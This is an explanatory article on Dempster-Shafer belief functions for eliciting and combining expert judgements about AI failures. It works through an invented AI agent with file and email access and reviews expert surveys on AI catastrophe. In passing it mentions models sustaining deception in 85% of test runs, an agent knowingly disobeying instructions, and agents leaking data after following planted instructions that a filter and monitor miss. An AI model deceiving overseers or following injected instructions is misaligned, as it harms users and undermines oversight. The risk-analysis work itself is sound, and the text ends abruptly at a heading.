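# Dempster-Shafer belief functions for expert judgements about AI system failures

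## What are belief functions, and why use them for AI failures?

Dempster-Shafer theory, or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical framework for reasoning from incomplete evidence. It gives each claim two numbers, where probability theory gives one. *Belief* is the weight of the evidence for the claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the weight of the evidence against it. The gap between them measures how much the evidence leaves undecided. The theory developed in the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers on medical expert systems became interested in it soon afterwards.

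The use of belief functions for AI risk is recent and so far little more than a proposal. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability is a poor way to express what experts know about AI catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability that AI will cause an apocalypse.) Lohn writes about disasters on the largest scale, but the same reasoning applies to smaller failures, such as an AI agent deleting a company's records. Smaller failures also have the advantage that people can eventually check what happened.

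### How far apart the experts are

In the MIT study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Assuming that governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. For dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception, cyber-offence and self-proliferation, the average was 21.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports much lower estimates from a different panel, whose experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

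Much of this contrast probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". For the MIT panel it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. For the Institute's panel it meant an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, or roughly 800 million deaths. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe for the MIT panel but not for the Institute's.

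Experts' estimates depend heavily on the threshold for harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The panel's figure for the far larger catastrophe by the same date was 2%. Estimates also depend on assumptions about the pace of AI progress. The median expert's probability for the larger catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

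The statistics also differ, because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the Institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A reader also can't add up the probabilities of the 18 risks to get the chance that at least one turns catastrophic, because the study did not ask about that and the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

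Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which two groups of eleven people estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Both groups used the same definition, which covered human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments), gave a median of 0.10%. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a median of 25%. Lohn opens his case with this 250-fold gap.

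Eight weeks of reading and argument barely changed the gap between the two groups. The sceptics' median ended at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%, although members of each group could summarise the other side's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would sway them. So the groups disagreed partly about what counts as evidence, which a probability can't show. These forecasts date from the spring of 2023 and are a poor guide to what the same people would say now, but they still illustrate the problem.

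Experts' answers depend on how a question is asked. When Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed AI researchers, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across versions of the question.

### Randomness and ignorance

Lohn starts with a die to explain what a single probability hides. A player has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank, and doesn't know what is on the other three. The player is then asked how likely a star is on the next roll.

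Only one face certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which is called the belief. Two faces certainly have none, so the other four could have one and the plausibility is 4/6. A player who wants a probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

The 1/3 assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. A player who gave each hidden face an even chance of carrying a star would get 1/6 + 3/12, or 5/12. The visible faces give no reason to prefer one probability over the other. Belief and plausibility need no such assumption, but they give a less definite answer.

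Risk analysts call randomness, such as which face will land upwards, *aleatoric* uncertainty. They call ignorance, such as not knowing what someone has etched on the hidden faces, *epistemic* uncertainty. More study can't make the roll less random, but turning the die over removes the ignorance completely. Belief and plausibility would then both equal the ordinary probability, which would be 1/6 if all three hidden faces were blank and 4/6 if all three had stars.

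According to Lohn, most real uncertainty mixes the two, and the mixture differs from field to field. Ordinary cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics, so methods for randomness often work well. AI catastrophes have no comparable record. He mentions an experiment in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time. That rate describes behaviour inside a test and doesn't show when a model would deceive anyone outside it, or how society would respond.

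This argument is persuasive for catastrophes, but less clearly so for the everyday failures of AI agents, because companies can log those incidents and a year of logs may replace much of the ignorance with statistics. But logs go out of date when a developer replaces the model or a company gives it new permissions, and some of the ignorance returns.

Ignorance could in principle also account for the gap between 0.10% and 25%. Lohn constructs an example in which both groups hold the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much weight they put on the case against it and how much they treat as unknown. The example is hypothetical because nobody asked the participants for these quantities. Based on the arguments the two groups gave, Lohn expects that their beliefs differed too.

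### Where the two numbers come from

The mathematics goes back to the statistician Arthur Dempster's *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967). Dempster begins with an ordinary probability measure on one space and a mapping that sends each point of that space to a *set* of points in a second space. Together, these give each claim about the second space a lower and an upper probability.

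Each face of the die has a probability of 1/6. The visible star goes to the set {star}, each visible blank goes to {blank}, and each hidden face goes to {star, blank}, because it could be either. The lower probability of a star is the total probability of the faces assigned to {star}, which is 1/6. The upper probability is the total for all faces whose set includes a star, which is 4/6.

Dempster also gave a rule, now named after him, for combining several sources of information. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a 1984 chapter for builders of medical expert systems, Gordon and Shortliffe trace the rule's special case with two possible answers to a 1764 book by Johann Heinrich Lambert.

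Glenn Shafer turned this into a theory of evidence in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, looks back on the book as the work that launched the theory. He read Dempster's lower probability as a degree of belief that the evidence justifies, and no longer required it to be a bound on some unknown true probability. This makes the theory usable with experts on AI failures, who can't count outcomes as they could count the faces of a die. They have to use judgement to turn test results, incident reports and a general sense of how such systems behave into weights.

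### The definitions, with an example

Suppose that a company gives an AI agent access to its files and email, and asks two experts what the agent's first serious failure will be within a year. (The company, the experts and their numbers are invented.) There are four possible answers:

- **D**: the agent destroys data by mistake.
- **L**: the agent leaks data after following planted instructions, for instance in an email from an attacker.
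- **S**: the agent knowingly acts against its instructions.
- **N**: there is no serious failure.

This list is the *frame of discernment*, or frame, written Θ. *Reasoning with random sets* (Cuzzolin, 2024) describes it as the set of possible answers to a problem, exactly one of which is correct. The word "first" in the question helps ensure that only one answer is correct. For example, an agent that wipes a folder in January and leaks a contract in March counts under D alone. The definition also assumes that the four answers cover everything that could happen, which is a lot to assume about a system with such open-ended behaviour.

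An expert's judgement takes the form of a *mass function* m, which distributes a total weight of one over sets of answers:

m(∅) = 0 and Σ m(A) = 1, where the sum runs over all sets A ⊆ Θ.

The empty set ∅ gets no mass because one of the answers must be true. A frame with four answers has sixteen subsets, including ∅ and Θ itself, but an expert needs to use only those on which there is evidence. Mass on a set supports the set as a whole and favours none of its members. Gordon and Shortliffe give the example of a patient with jaundice and four possible diagnoses. One finding supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to the degree 0.6 but does not distinguish between them. The physician puts 0.6 on that pair and leaves the other 0.4 on the whole frame, where it does not count against the pair. In a probability distribution, the 0.4 would have to go to the remaining diagnoses, as if the finding had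 supported them.

Expert 1 assigns the following masses:

m({D}) = 0.3, m({D, L}) = 0.3, m(Θ) = 0.4.

The 0.3 on D might come from incidents in which similar agents deleted files. The 0.3 on the pair might reflect loose access permissions, which make both accidental destruction and leaks easier. The remaining 0.4 is *ignorance*, mass assigned to the whole frame that doesn't favor any answer over another.

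Expert 2 sees things differently:

m({N}) = 0.5, m({S}) = 0.2, m(Θ) = 0.3.

Perhaps this expert has watched the agent run a long trial without trouble, which supports N, and has also seen a few test results in which the underlying model ignored an instruction it had evidently understood.

Belief in a claim A adds up the mass on all sets that lie wholly inside A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), where the sum runs over all B ⊆ A.

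Plausibility adds up the mass on all sets that are compatible with A, meaning those that share at least one answer with it:

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), where the sum runs over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅.

The plausibility of A also equals one minus the belief in not-A. The two formulas agree because every set either shares an answer with A or lies entirely outside it.

Take the claim "some serious failure", which is the set {D, L, S}. For Expert 1, both {D} and {D, L} lie inside it, so the belief is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The mass on Θ is compatible with failure too, which brings the plausibility to 1. For Expert 2, only {S} lies inside the claim, so the belief is 0.2. Adding the 0.3 on Θ gives a plausibility of 0.5. The same arithmetic works for every other claim:

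| Claim | Expert 1: belief | Expert 1: plausibility | Expert 2: belief | Expert 2: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| L | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| S | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| N | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D or L | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Some serious failure | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Some entries would be impossible for probabilities. Expert 1's belief in D is 0.3 and in L is 0, yet the belief in "D or L" is 0.6, more than their sum, because half of that support is assigned only to the pair. The gap between belief and plausibility can also exceed the expert's ignorance. For D, Expert 1's gap is 0.7, although only 0.4 of the mass lies on Θ. The other 0.3 comes from the pair {D, L}, because this expert knows something about that kind of failure but not enough to tell destruction from leakage.

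One expert's belief and plausibility can be read as the lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence allows. On this reading, Expert 1 could accept any probability of failure from 0.6 upwards, and Expert 2 any from 0.2 to 0.5. These ranges do not overlap, so the experts disagree even after allowing for what each does not know, and anyone who combines their judgements has to deal with that conflict. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility may no longer be probability bounds after an analyst has combined conflicting assessments.

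### Full knowledge of the odds, and none

Ordinary probability is the special case of a belief function in which the expert puts all the mass on single answers. Suppose an expert puts 0.1 on D, 0.1 on L, 0.05 on S and 0.75 on N. Each single answer is either inside a claim or outside it, so the claim's belief and plausibility both equal its ordinary probability, which for "some serious failure" is 0.25. Such an expert may still be quite unsure what will happen, just as someone who has inspected all six faces of a die is unsure of the next roll.

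At the opposite extreme, the expert knows nothing relevant and puts all the mass on Θ. Every claim short of the whole frame then has a belief of 0, and every claim that includes at least one answer has a plausibility of 1. Gordon and Shortliffe distinguish the two extremes by the width of the interval between belief and plausibility, which is 0 for a probability distribution and 1 for total ignorance. The usual Bayesian substitute for total ignorance gives each answer an equal probability, which is 0.25 for each of their four diagnoses. They object that this conveys more information than the evidence contains.

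In the AI agent example, an expert with no evidence who gives each of the four answers 0.25 has declared a 75% chance of a serious failure. If the company had offered only two answers, "failure" and "no failure", the same expert would have said 50%. The extra 25 points come entirely from the company's decision to list three kinds of failure separately. If the expert instead puts all the mass on Θ, the belief in failure is 0 and the plausibility is 1 with either list.

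## What would an expert be asked, and what would the answers mean?

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but to add two questions. The first is "How certain are you that this risk will occur?" or, in a wording he prefers, "How strong is the evidence supporting this hypothetical outcome?" The second is how certain the expert is that the risk will *not* occur, or how strong the evidence against it is.

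An analyst then writes the answers as a *confidence triplet*, [C, N, I], where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe, and I is ignorance, the remainder when C and N are subtracted from one. C is the belief in catastrophe and C + I is its plausibility. The die with three hidden faces has the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

A triplet is a mass function on a frame with only two answers, so it suits any yes-or-no claim. For the company's AI agent, Expert 1's triplet for the claim "some serious failure" is [0.6, 0, 0.4] and Expert 2's is [0.2, 0.5, 0.3]. These triplets don't show that Expert 1 suspects accidents and leaks while Expert 2 suspects disobedience, because both suspicions are counted in C. To keep the suspicions separate, the company would have to ask about each kind of failure or use the full frame.

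"How certain are you?" sounds like a request for a probability. An expert may answer 25% to one question and, out of habit, 75% to the other, which leaves nothing for ignorance, perhaps unintentionally. Asking about evidence makes this less likely, but an expert who finds the evidence strong on both sides may answer 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to more than one. The interviewer therefore has to explain beforehand that the two answers can't add up to more than one.

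### What a stated 25% leaves open

Lohn shows that very different triplets can give the same probability, such as the concerned group's 25% in the 2023 forecasting experiment. He converts a triplet to a probability by ignoring I and dividing C by C + N, which is one of several possible conversions.

| Hypothetical triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, no ignorance: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
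| Concerned, high ignorance: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| Concerned, same belief as sceptics: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |
| Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |

More research would not change the answer of an expert with no ignorance. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way, so a few good studies could change the answer a lot. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which of these two experts gave that answer.

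The last two rows give the full triplets for Lohn's example of two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 but whose beliefs are equal. He also considers the simpler possibility that the concerned experts said "probability" when they meant belief, in which case their triplet might be [0.25, 0, 0.75].

All these triplets are hypothetical. When Lohn published his brief in May 2026, he had not seen anyone explore belief and plausibility for AI risk. He notes that the researchers who ran the 2023 experiment have since called for giving more weight to alternative frameworks, including Dempster-Shafer.

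If an expert has already given an honest probability p, Lohn suggests that one more question is enough to recover the triplet. An analyst could ask how plausible the outcome is. N is then one minus the plausibility, and C is p × N / (1 − p). A probability of 0.25 and a plausibility of 0.997 give N = 0.003 and C = 0.001. But small changes in the plausibility can greatly change C, the belief. If the expert rounds the plausibility to 0.99, C more than triples, to 0.0033, and at 0.9 it is 0.033. Few people could say which of these plausibilities they mean, so direct questions about the evidence seem safer.

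### Belief as a lower bound

The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990) that many states of partial knowledge about probabilities don't fit any belief function. This is a problem for the many users of the theory who treat belief as a lower bound on an unknown probability. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and an expert knows only that none has a probability above 1/2. Each outcome should then have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/2. If one outcome has a plausibility of 1/2, the other two together must have a belief of 1/2. Single outcomes with a belief of 0 have no mass, so each of the three pairs needs a mass of 1/2. The total would be 1.5, but masses must add up to 1.

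Pearl concedes that people seldom know such precise bounds. His next example, two events with known probabilities and an unknown overlap, is more common. An AI agent might have two safeguards, a filter and a monitor, each of which misses half of all planted instructions, with no record of whether they miss the same ones. A planted instruction could be caught by both, only the filter, only the monitor, or neither. Any of these four outcomes could have a probability of 0, so each gets a belief of 0. But "the filter misses", "the filter catches", "the monitor misses" and "the monitor catches" each cover two outcomes and have a belief of exactly 1/2. Each of these four pairs therefore needs a mass of 1/2, for a total of 2, but masses must sum to 1.

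Pearl considers conditional knowledge the most serious gap. Experts often know what tends to happen under some condition but not how common the condition is. Suppose an expert is 90% sure an agent will fail seriously if it has full access to the company's files, and 70% sure if its access is restricted, but doesn't know which access it has. By common sense, the support for failure should be between 0.7 and 0.9. Builders of expert systems usually encoded each "if" statement as a mass on "either the condition is false or the conclusion is true". Failure follows only if both statements hold, so Dempster's rule multiplies the two masses and gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. An analyst who elicits "if" statements from AI experts could make this error without noticing, because 0.63 looks reasonable.

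Even where a belief function fits the bounds at first, combining it with other sources may make the bounds wrong. *Confidence Factors, Empiricism and the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Lemmer, 2013) gives the example of an urn with equal numbers of three types of ball. Type a is light and red, type b is heavy and red, and type c is heavy and blue. A weight sensor reports "a" for a third of the balls and "b or c" for the rest. A colour sensor reports "a or b" for two thirds and "c" for the rest. Each sensor alone gives correct bounds on the share of every type. But Dempster's rule combines them by multiplying the masses, dropping incompatible pairs and rescaling the rest. This gives a belief and a plausibility of 1/4 for type a and 1/2 for type b, although the true share of each is 1/3.

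Something similar happens in the three prisoners puzzle, which Pearl uses to attack the way belief functions change with new information. One of three prisoners will be executed, and each has a 1/3 probability of being chosen. The first prisoner persuades the jailer to name one of the other two who will go free, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is condemned, the jailer could have named either of the others, and would have named the second with some probability x. Bayes' theorem puts the first prisoner's probability of dying at x / (1 + x), which could be anything from 0 to 1/2 because nobody knows x.

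A belief function gives a mass of 1/3 to each prisoner's execution and leaves the jailer's choice open. The jailer's answer rules out the second prisoner's execution, and rescaling the other two masses gives the first prisoner's execution a belief and a plausibility of 1/2. This leaves no gap between the two numbers, even though nobody has learned anything about the jailer's habits. The result would be the same if the jailer had named the third prisoner, so the first prisoner's belief that he will be executed rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears.

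### Belief as the word of a witness

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer says he chose the name "belief functions" to distinguish them from probability bounds. His main example is a witness called Betty, who tells him a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience, witnesses like Betty are reliable 90% of the time, so he gives the claim a belief of 0.9. He assigns the remaining 0.1 to the whole frame, because an unreliable Betty may still be right.

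The 90% is the frequency of reliable witnesses among those earlier witnesses, none of whom told Shafer that a tree had fallen on his car. It has nothing to do with how often trees hit cars. Pearl complains that people want the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence. Shafer answers that sometimes no such probability exists, because nobody has a convincing way to construct it, and so the belief can't be a bound on it.

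An AI expert would be asked how often evidence of this kind has been reliable. People who have read hundreds of incident reports may have a rough answer. But if Betty is reliable, what she said is true, whereas a reliable report that another agent deleted a folder last year doesn't establish what this agent will do. Shafer has a more general story for evidence that could mean several things. Someone receives a coded message and knows the probability of each code that the sender might have used. Decoding the message with each code gives different sets of possible answers, and each set receives the probability of its code. Expert 1's masses would then mean that the evidence has a 30% chance of pointing to destroyed data, a 30% chance of pointing to destruction or a leak, and a 40% chance of not favouring any outcome. The story is coherent, but it is hard to see where an expert would get the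 30%.

Shafer also answers the three prisoners objection. He argues that a Bayesian who simply eliminates the second prisoner also arrives at 1/2, so the fault isn't peculiar to belief functions. The jailer selects his information in a biased way, since he never names the man who asked, and Dempster's rule requires that there be no such bias. This defence seems right, but it means that an interviewer should also ask how the evidence reached the expert. A developer that publishes only its reassuring test results introduces a similar bias.

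Philippe Smets, who developed a version of the theory called the transferable belief model, rejected any underlying probability. Klopotek (2017), in *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function*, quotes his warning that the theory is "not a model for poorly known probabilities". Smets also complained that critics compared the numbers at one moment and neglected how beliefs change with new evidence, for which the rival interpretations lead to different rules. Klopotek finds this position unhelpful for practical systems. He argues that if belief has no link to any frequency, people who use a computer to calculate it can learn only what they have to think. Philosophers still dispute whether to detach belief from probability. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, defends a model based on belief functions against one based on sets of probabilities.

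### Belief as the chance of a proof

Pearl interprets belief in a claim as the probability that the evidence *proves* it. The available evidence might support any of several theories, each with some probability. The belief in a claim is the total probability of the theories that logically imply it. If no theory implies either the claim or its negation, both have a belief of 0.

Pearl uses an example about a sandwich to show how odd this can be. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter chooses his guess by tossing a fair coin. Paul's probability of winning is 50%, but his belief in winning is 0, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If Paul learns that the filling is ham, or that it is turkey, his belief rises to 0.5, because one side of the coin now guarantees a win. Pearl argues that if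 two opposite assumptions each lead to a belief of 0.5, the belief without either assumption should also be 0.5. Someone who acts on belief alone could pay for useless information because it would raise their belief.

Shafer does not accept this as a general principle. He argues that it is compelling only when a person knows in advance that they will receive one of exactly two pieces of information. But Pearl's example meets that condition, so it still counts against using belief as a direct guide to action.

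For some questions, the chance of a proof is the right quantity. The manager of a construction project may want to know the probability that a shortage will *force* a design change, rather than the probability that someone will choose to make one. In diagnosis, however, an engineer wants to know whether a component is faulty, and seldom cares about the chance that the evidence will prove it. Questions about AI failures are usually like the engineer's. Very little evidence could prove that an agent will destroy data within the next year, so an expert who took "proof" seriously would give a belief near 0 to almost every failure.

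Another reason Shafer dislikes talk of "probability of provability" is that it suggests that listening to witnesses like Betty will prove 90% of the time that a tree has fallen on his car, when most of them will talk about something else. The 90% is how often such witnesses are reliable across many topics, and it bears on the tree only because Betty is talking about the tree on this occasion.

### Why the expert must know which meaning applies

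Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, trace many of the theory's apparent problems to a confusion between two uses of belief functions. A belief function can serve as a generalised probability, which describes a person's whole state of opinion and can sensibly be updated when new information arrives. It can also represent evidence, which transforms one state of opinion into another and can sensibly be combined with other evidence, for example by Dempster's rule. Problems arise when an analyst combines opinions as if they were evidence.

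If we read Expert 2's masses as bounds on a probability, the chance of a serious failure by the AI agent is between 20% and 50%.

Suppose instead that the masses describe evidence, and that the company starts with its own probabilities of 10% for destroyed data, 10% for a leak, 5% for disobedience and 75% for no failure. Pearl shows that Dempster's rule then amounts to multiplying each starting probability by Expert 2's plausibility for that answer and rescaling the products to add up to 1. The products are 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for destroyed data, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for a leak, 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for disobedience and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 for no failure. The three failures make up 0.085 of the total of 0.685, so the company's probability of a serious failure falls from 25% to about 12%, well below the range that the same masses gave when read as bounds.

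People mix the two uses in everyday speech. Pearl observes that someone who says "I think it's true but I'm only 20% sure" still expects the listener to believe it more than before. A listener who had put the claim at 25% would lower that to 20% if they took the remark as a probability. If they took it as evidence, a mass of 0.2 on the claim would multiply its odds by 1 / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25, and raise 25% to about 29%. Pearl thought belief functions might be most useful for translating such remarks into a form that ordinary probability can use.

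The same person can also give three different answers based on one piece of evidence. If the agent ignored an instruction in 20 of 100 trial runs, an expert might say 0.1 when asked for a probability of disobedience that she would regard as a safe minimum, 0.5 when asked how often trials like these have been a reliable guide, and 0 when asked whether the trials prove that the agent will disobey in use. None of these answers is wrong, but averaging or combining them across experts would give a meaningless result. Lohn's phrase "how strong is the evidence" is closest to the witness reading, but an expert could interpret it in any of the three ways. A questionnaire would need to use one reading and explain it with an example.

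### Other ways to obtain the numbers

According to Pearl, analysts often ask for the highest probability that an expert is willing to commit to a claim and to its negation, and use the two answers as masses. They can also ask for an interval, which is easy to convert to masses for a yes-or-no claim. If an expert puts the probability of failure between 0.1 and 0.4, the triplet is [0.1, 0.6, 0.3], with 0.1 on failure, 0.6 on no failure and 0.3 uncommitted. With three or more possible outcomes, the conversion can fail because separate intervals may not fit any mass function, as in Pearl's example with three outcomes.

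Experts who are reluctant to give numbers could rank claims instead. Suppose an expert says only that the evidence for destroyed data is stronger than the evidence for a leak. An analyst can treat this as a constraint on the two beliefs and have a computer find the mass function that satisfies it while committing to as little as possible. If the analyst decides that "stronger" means a difference of at least 0.1, the result is 0.1 on destroyed data and 0.9 on the whole frame. This is easy for the expert, but the result depends on the analyst's choice of 0.1. Comparisons between *probabilities* are harder to use. In 1990, Pearl knew of no effective procedure for deciding whether any belief function fits such comparisons.

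Verbal answers need a similar decision about numbers. In a dissertation on spacecraft design, *Uncertainty Assessment in High-Risk Environments Using Probability, Evidence Theory and Expert Judgment*, Bondi (2007) gave NASA experts a questionnaire about the heat protection of a future crew vehicle and turned their qualitative answers into masses. Analysts could do the same with phrases such as "weak evidence" and "strong evidence" in a questionnaire about AI failures. They would have to decide whether "strong" means 0.6 or 0.9, and experts may not all mean the same thing by it.

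*Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (Hummel and Landy, 1986) offers an interpretation that avoids numerical judgements. Each member of a panel lists the answers they consider possible, and the mass on a set is the share of members who gave exactly that list. If three out of ten listed only destroyed data, three listed destroyed data or a leak, and four ruled nothing out, the panel would have the same masses as Expert 1. These masses have a clear meaning, but they describe the spread of opinion in a group, not the strength of any member's evidence.

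When there are enough records, analysts can use them instead of asking experts. *Constructing Belief Functions from Sample Data Using Multinomial Confidence Regions* (Denœux, 2006) derives masses from counts of past outcomes. A company with a year of incident logs could use this method for common failures and ask experts about rare ones.

An analyst may also doubt the expert. *Discounting* moves part of a source's mass to ignorance because the source may be unreliable. For a source with reliability r, the new masses are:

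m′(A) = r × m(A) for every set A other than Θ, and m′(Θ) = r × m(Θ) + (1 − r).

In Lohn's example, an expert gives the triplet [0.2, 0.8, 0], and an analyst considers the expert 30% reliable. The triplet then becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The belief in catastrophe drops from 0.2 to 0.06, while its plausibility rises from 0.2 to 0.76. Dividing C by C + N still gives 0.2, so someone who saw only that probability could not tell that the analyst had discarded most of the expert's testimony.

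The 30% is Lohn's illustration, and a real analyst would have to justify such a figure. Discounting may also count the same doubt twice, because Expert 2 has already left 0.3 to ignorance, perhaps out of modesty about how well anyone can judge AI agents. Discounting at 30% turns [0.2, 0.5, 0.3] into [0.06, 0.15, 0.79]. An interviewer should find out which doubts the expert has already allowed for before the analyst applies a discount.

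### Can people give such judgements?

A triplet requires only two numbers. A full mass function can require many more, because a frame with n answers has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. The four answers in the AI agent example give 15 sets, and a frame with 24 answers, one for each risk in the MIT study, gives 16,777,215. A probability distribution over 24 answers needs at most 24 numbers. Using full mass functions in practice depends on whether people can pick out the few sets that their evidence supports and give them sensible weights.

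Shafer and Tversky, in *Weighing Evidence*, treat any such judgement as a thought experiment, and compare belief functions and Bayesian probability as two languages for expressing the result. Curley and Golden (1994), in *Using belief functions to represent degrees of belief*, tested whether people can learn to use belief functions by training volunteers and giving them evidence from a hypothetical legal case. The volunteers could use belief functions, but with clear limits. Only 59% of their answers put weight on the sets the evidence pointed to and on no others except the whole frame.

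Better training helped a great deal. *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence* (Curley, 2007) reports that two later experiments by Golden reached 92% and 96%. Golden also asked people to repeat their judgements and found the numbers reliable, though with room for improvement.

In Curley's own experiment, 66 graduate students, none of them in law, assessed a murder case with seven suspects, which allows up to 127 masses. In training, they learned to divide a total belief of one among sets of suspects, and to choose the sets before the numbers. Each student then judged 18 individual pieces of evidence, 4 pairs and 17 groups of three. In 95% of the 1,188 answers about individual pieces, students put weight only on the suspects the evidence implicated or on the whole frame.

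The students also expressed less ignorance as they received more evidence. On average they left 0.53 of their belief on the whole frame after one piece of evidence, 0.32 after two and 0.20 after three. When every piece pointed to the same suspect, 22 of the 33 students who judged that sequence reduced their ignorance at both steps. This suggests that people understand ignorance as the theory requires, as something that more evidence removes.

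The students agreed much less about the numbers. A partial fingerprint match received an average of 0.64 (standard deviation 0.28), and the lack of an alibi received 0.52 (standard deviation 0.32). The averages were in a reasonable order, since a matching blood type scored 0.83 and a missing baseball, with a baseball fan among the suspects, scored only 0.21. But two students who read the same paragraph could easily differ by 0.3 or more, and nothing in the design could show which was right.

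The students also differed in how they handled conflicting evidence. Curley compared their answers with two rules. Dempster's rule rescales the remaining masses after a conflict, while the other adds the conflicting mass to ignorance. The students left an average of 0.27 to ignorance, close to the 0.25 that Dempster's rule predicted and well below the 0.44 that the other rule predicted. But the answers varied widely. Of 524 answers, 219 left less to ignorance than Dempster's rule and 127 left more than the other rule. Only 25 of the 66 students followed any consistent pattern. Of those 25, eight became markedly less willing to commit when the evidence conflicted, while most of the rest continued to narrow down the suspects.

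The results are encouraging for the qualitative part of the task, but the murder case was much easier than a judgement about AI. The police had assured the students that the list of suspects was complete and that the murderer had acted alone. A table showed which suspects each piece of evidence implicated, so students could often find the right set by copying the names marked "yes". An expert reviewing test results and incident reports has no such table, and has to decide which failures each one supports before giving it any weight.

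## How are experts' judgements combined, and when do they count as independent?

When several experts each supply a mass function, an analyst usually has to combine them into one. Lohn distinguishes two reasons for doing so. If each expert has evidence that the others lack, agreement between them should make the combined judgement firmer than any single one. If the experts have read the same articles but drawn different conclusions, the combined judgement should lie somewhere between theirs. Dempster's rule suits the first purpose, but using it for the second can turn weak evidence into near certainty.

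### Dempster's rule with two witnesses

Lohn explains the rule with a murder trial in which the murderer acted alone. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. An accusation is true if the witness is reliable and gives the jury no information otherwise.

Provided that one witness's reliability has no bearing on the other's, the jury can multiply the probabilities:

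| Mrs Peacock | Miss Scarlett | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Impossible |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum did it |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | It could be anyone |

The first case can't be true, because the witnesses named different people. The numbers for the other three cases add up to 0.40, so the jury divides each by 0.40 to make them add up to one. The belief that Mustard did it is 0.5, the belief that Plum did it is 0.375, and the remaining 0.125 is ignorance. Mrs Peacock's word alone would have given a belief of 0.8 in Mustard's guilt. If both witnesses had accused him, all four cases would have been possible and the belief would have been 0.95.

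The general rule does the same with any two mass functions. It multiplies every mass in one by every mass in the other, and gives each product to the answers that the two sets share:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − K), where the sum runs over all B and C with B ∩ C = A, for every non-empty A.

K is the *conflict*, the total of the products whose sets share no answer:

K = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), where the sum runs over all B and C with B ∩ C = ∅.

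In the trial, K is 0.6. If K is 1, the sources contradict each other completely and the rule gives no result. An analyst can combine the experts' judgements in any order, adding one expert at a time. Hummel and Landy show that the analyst can also leave the rescaling until the end. Rescaling is the most disputed step, and other rules deal with the conflict differently.

### What the rule takes for granted

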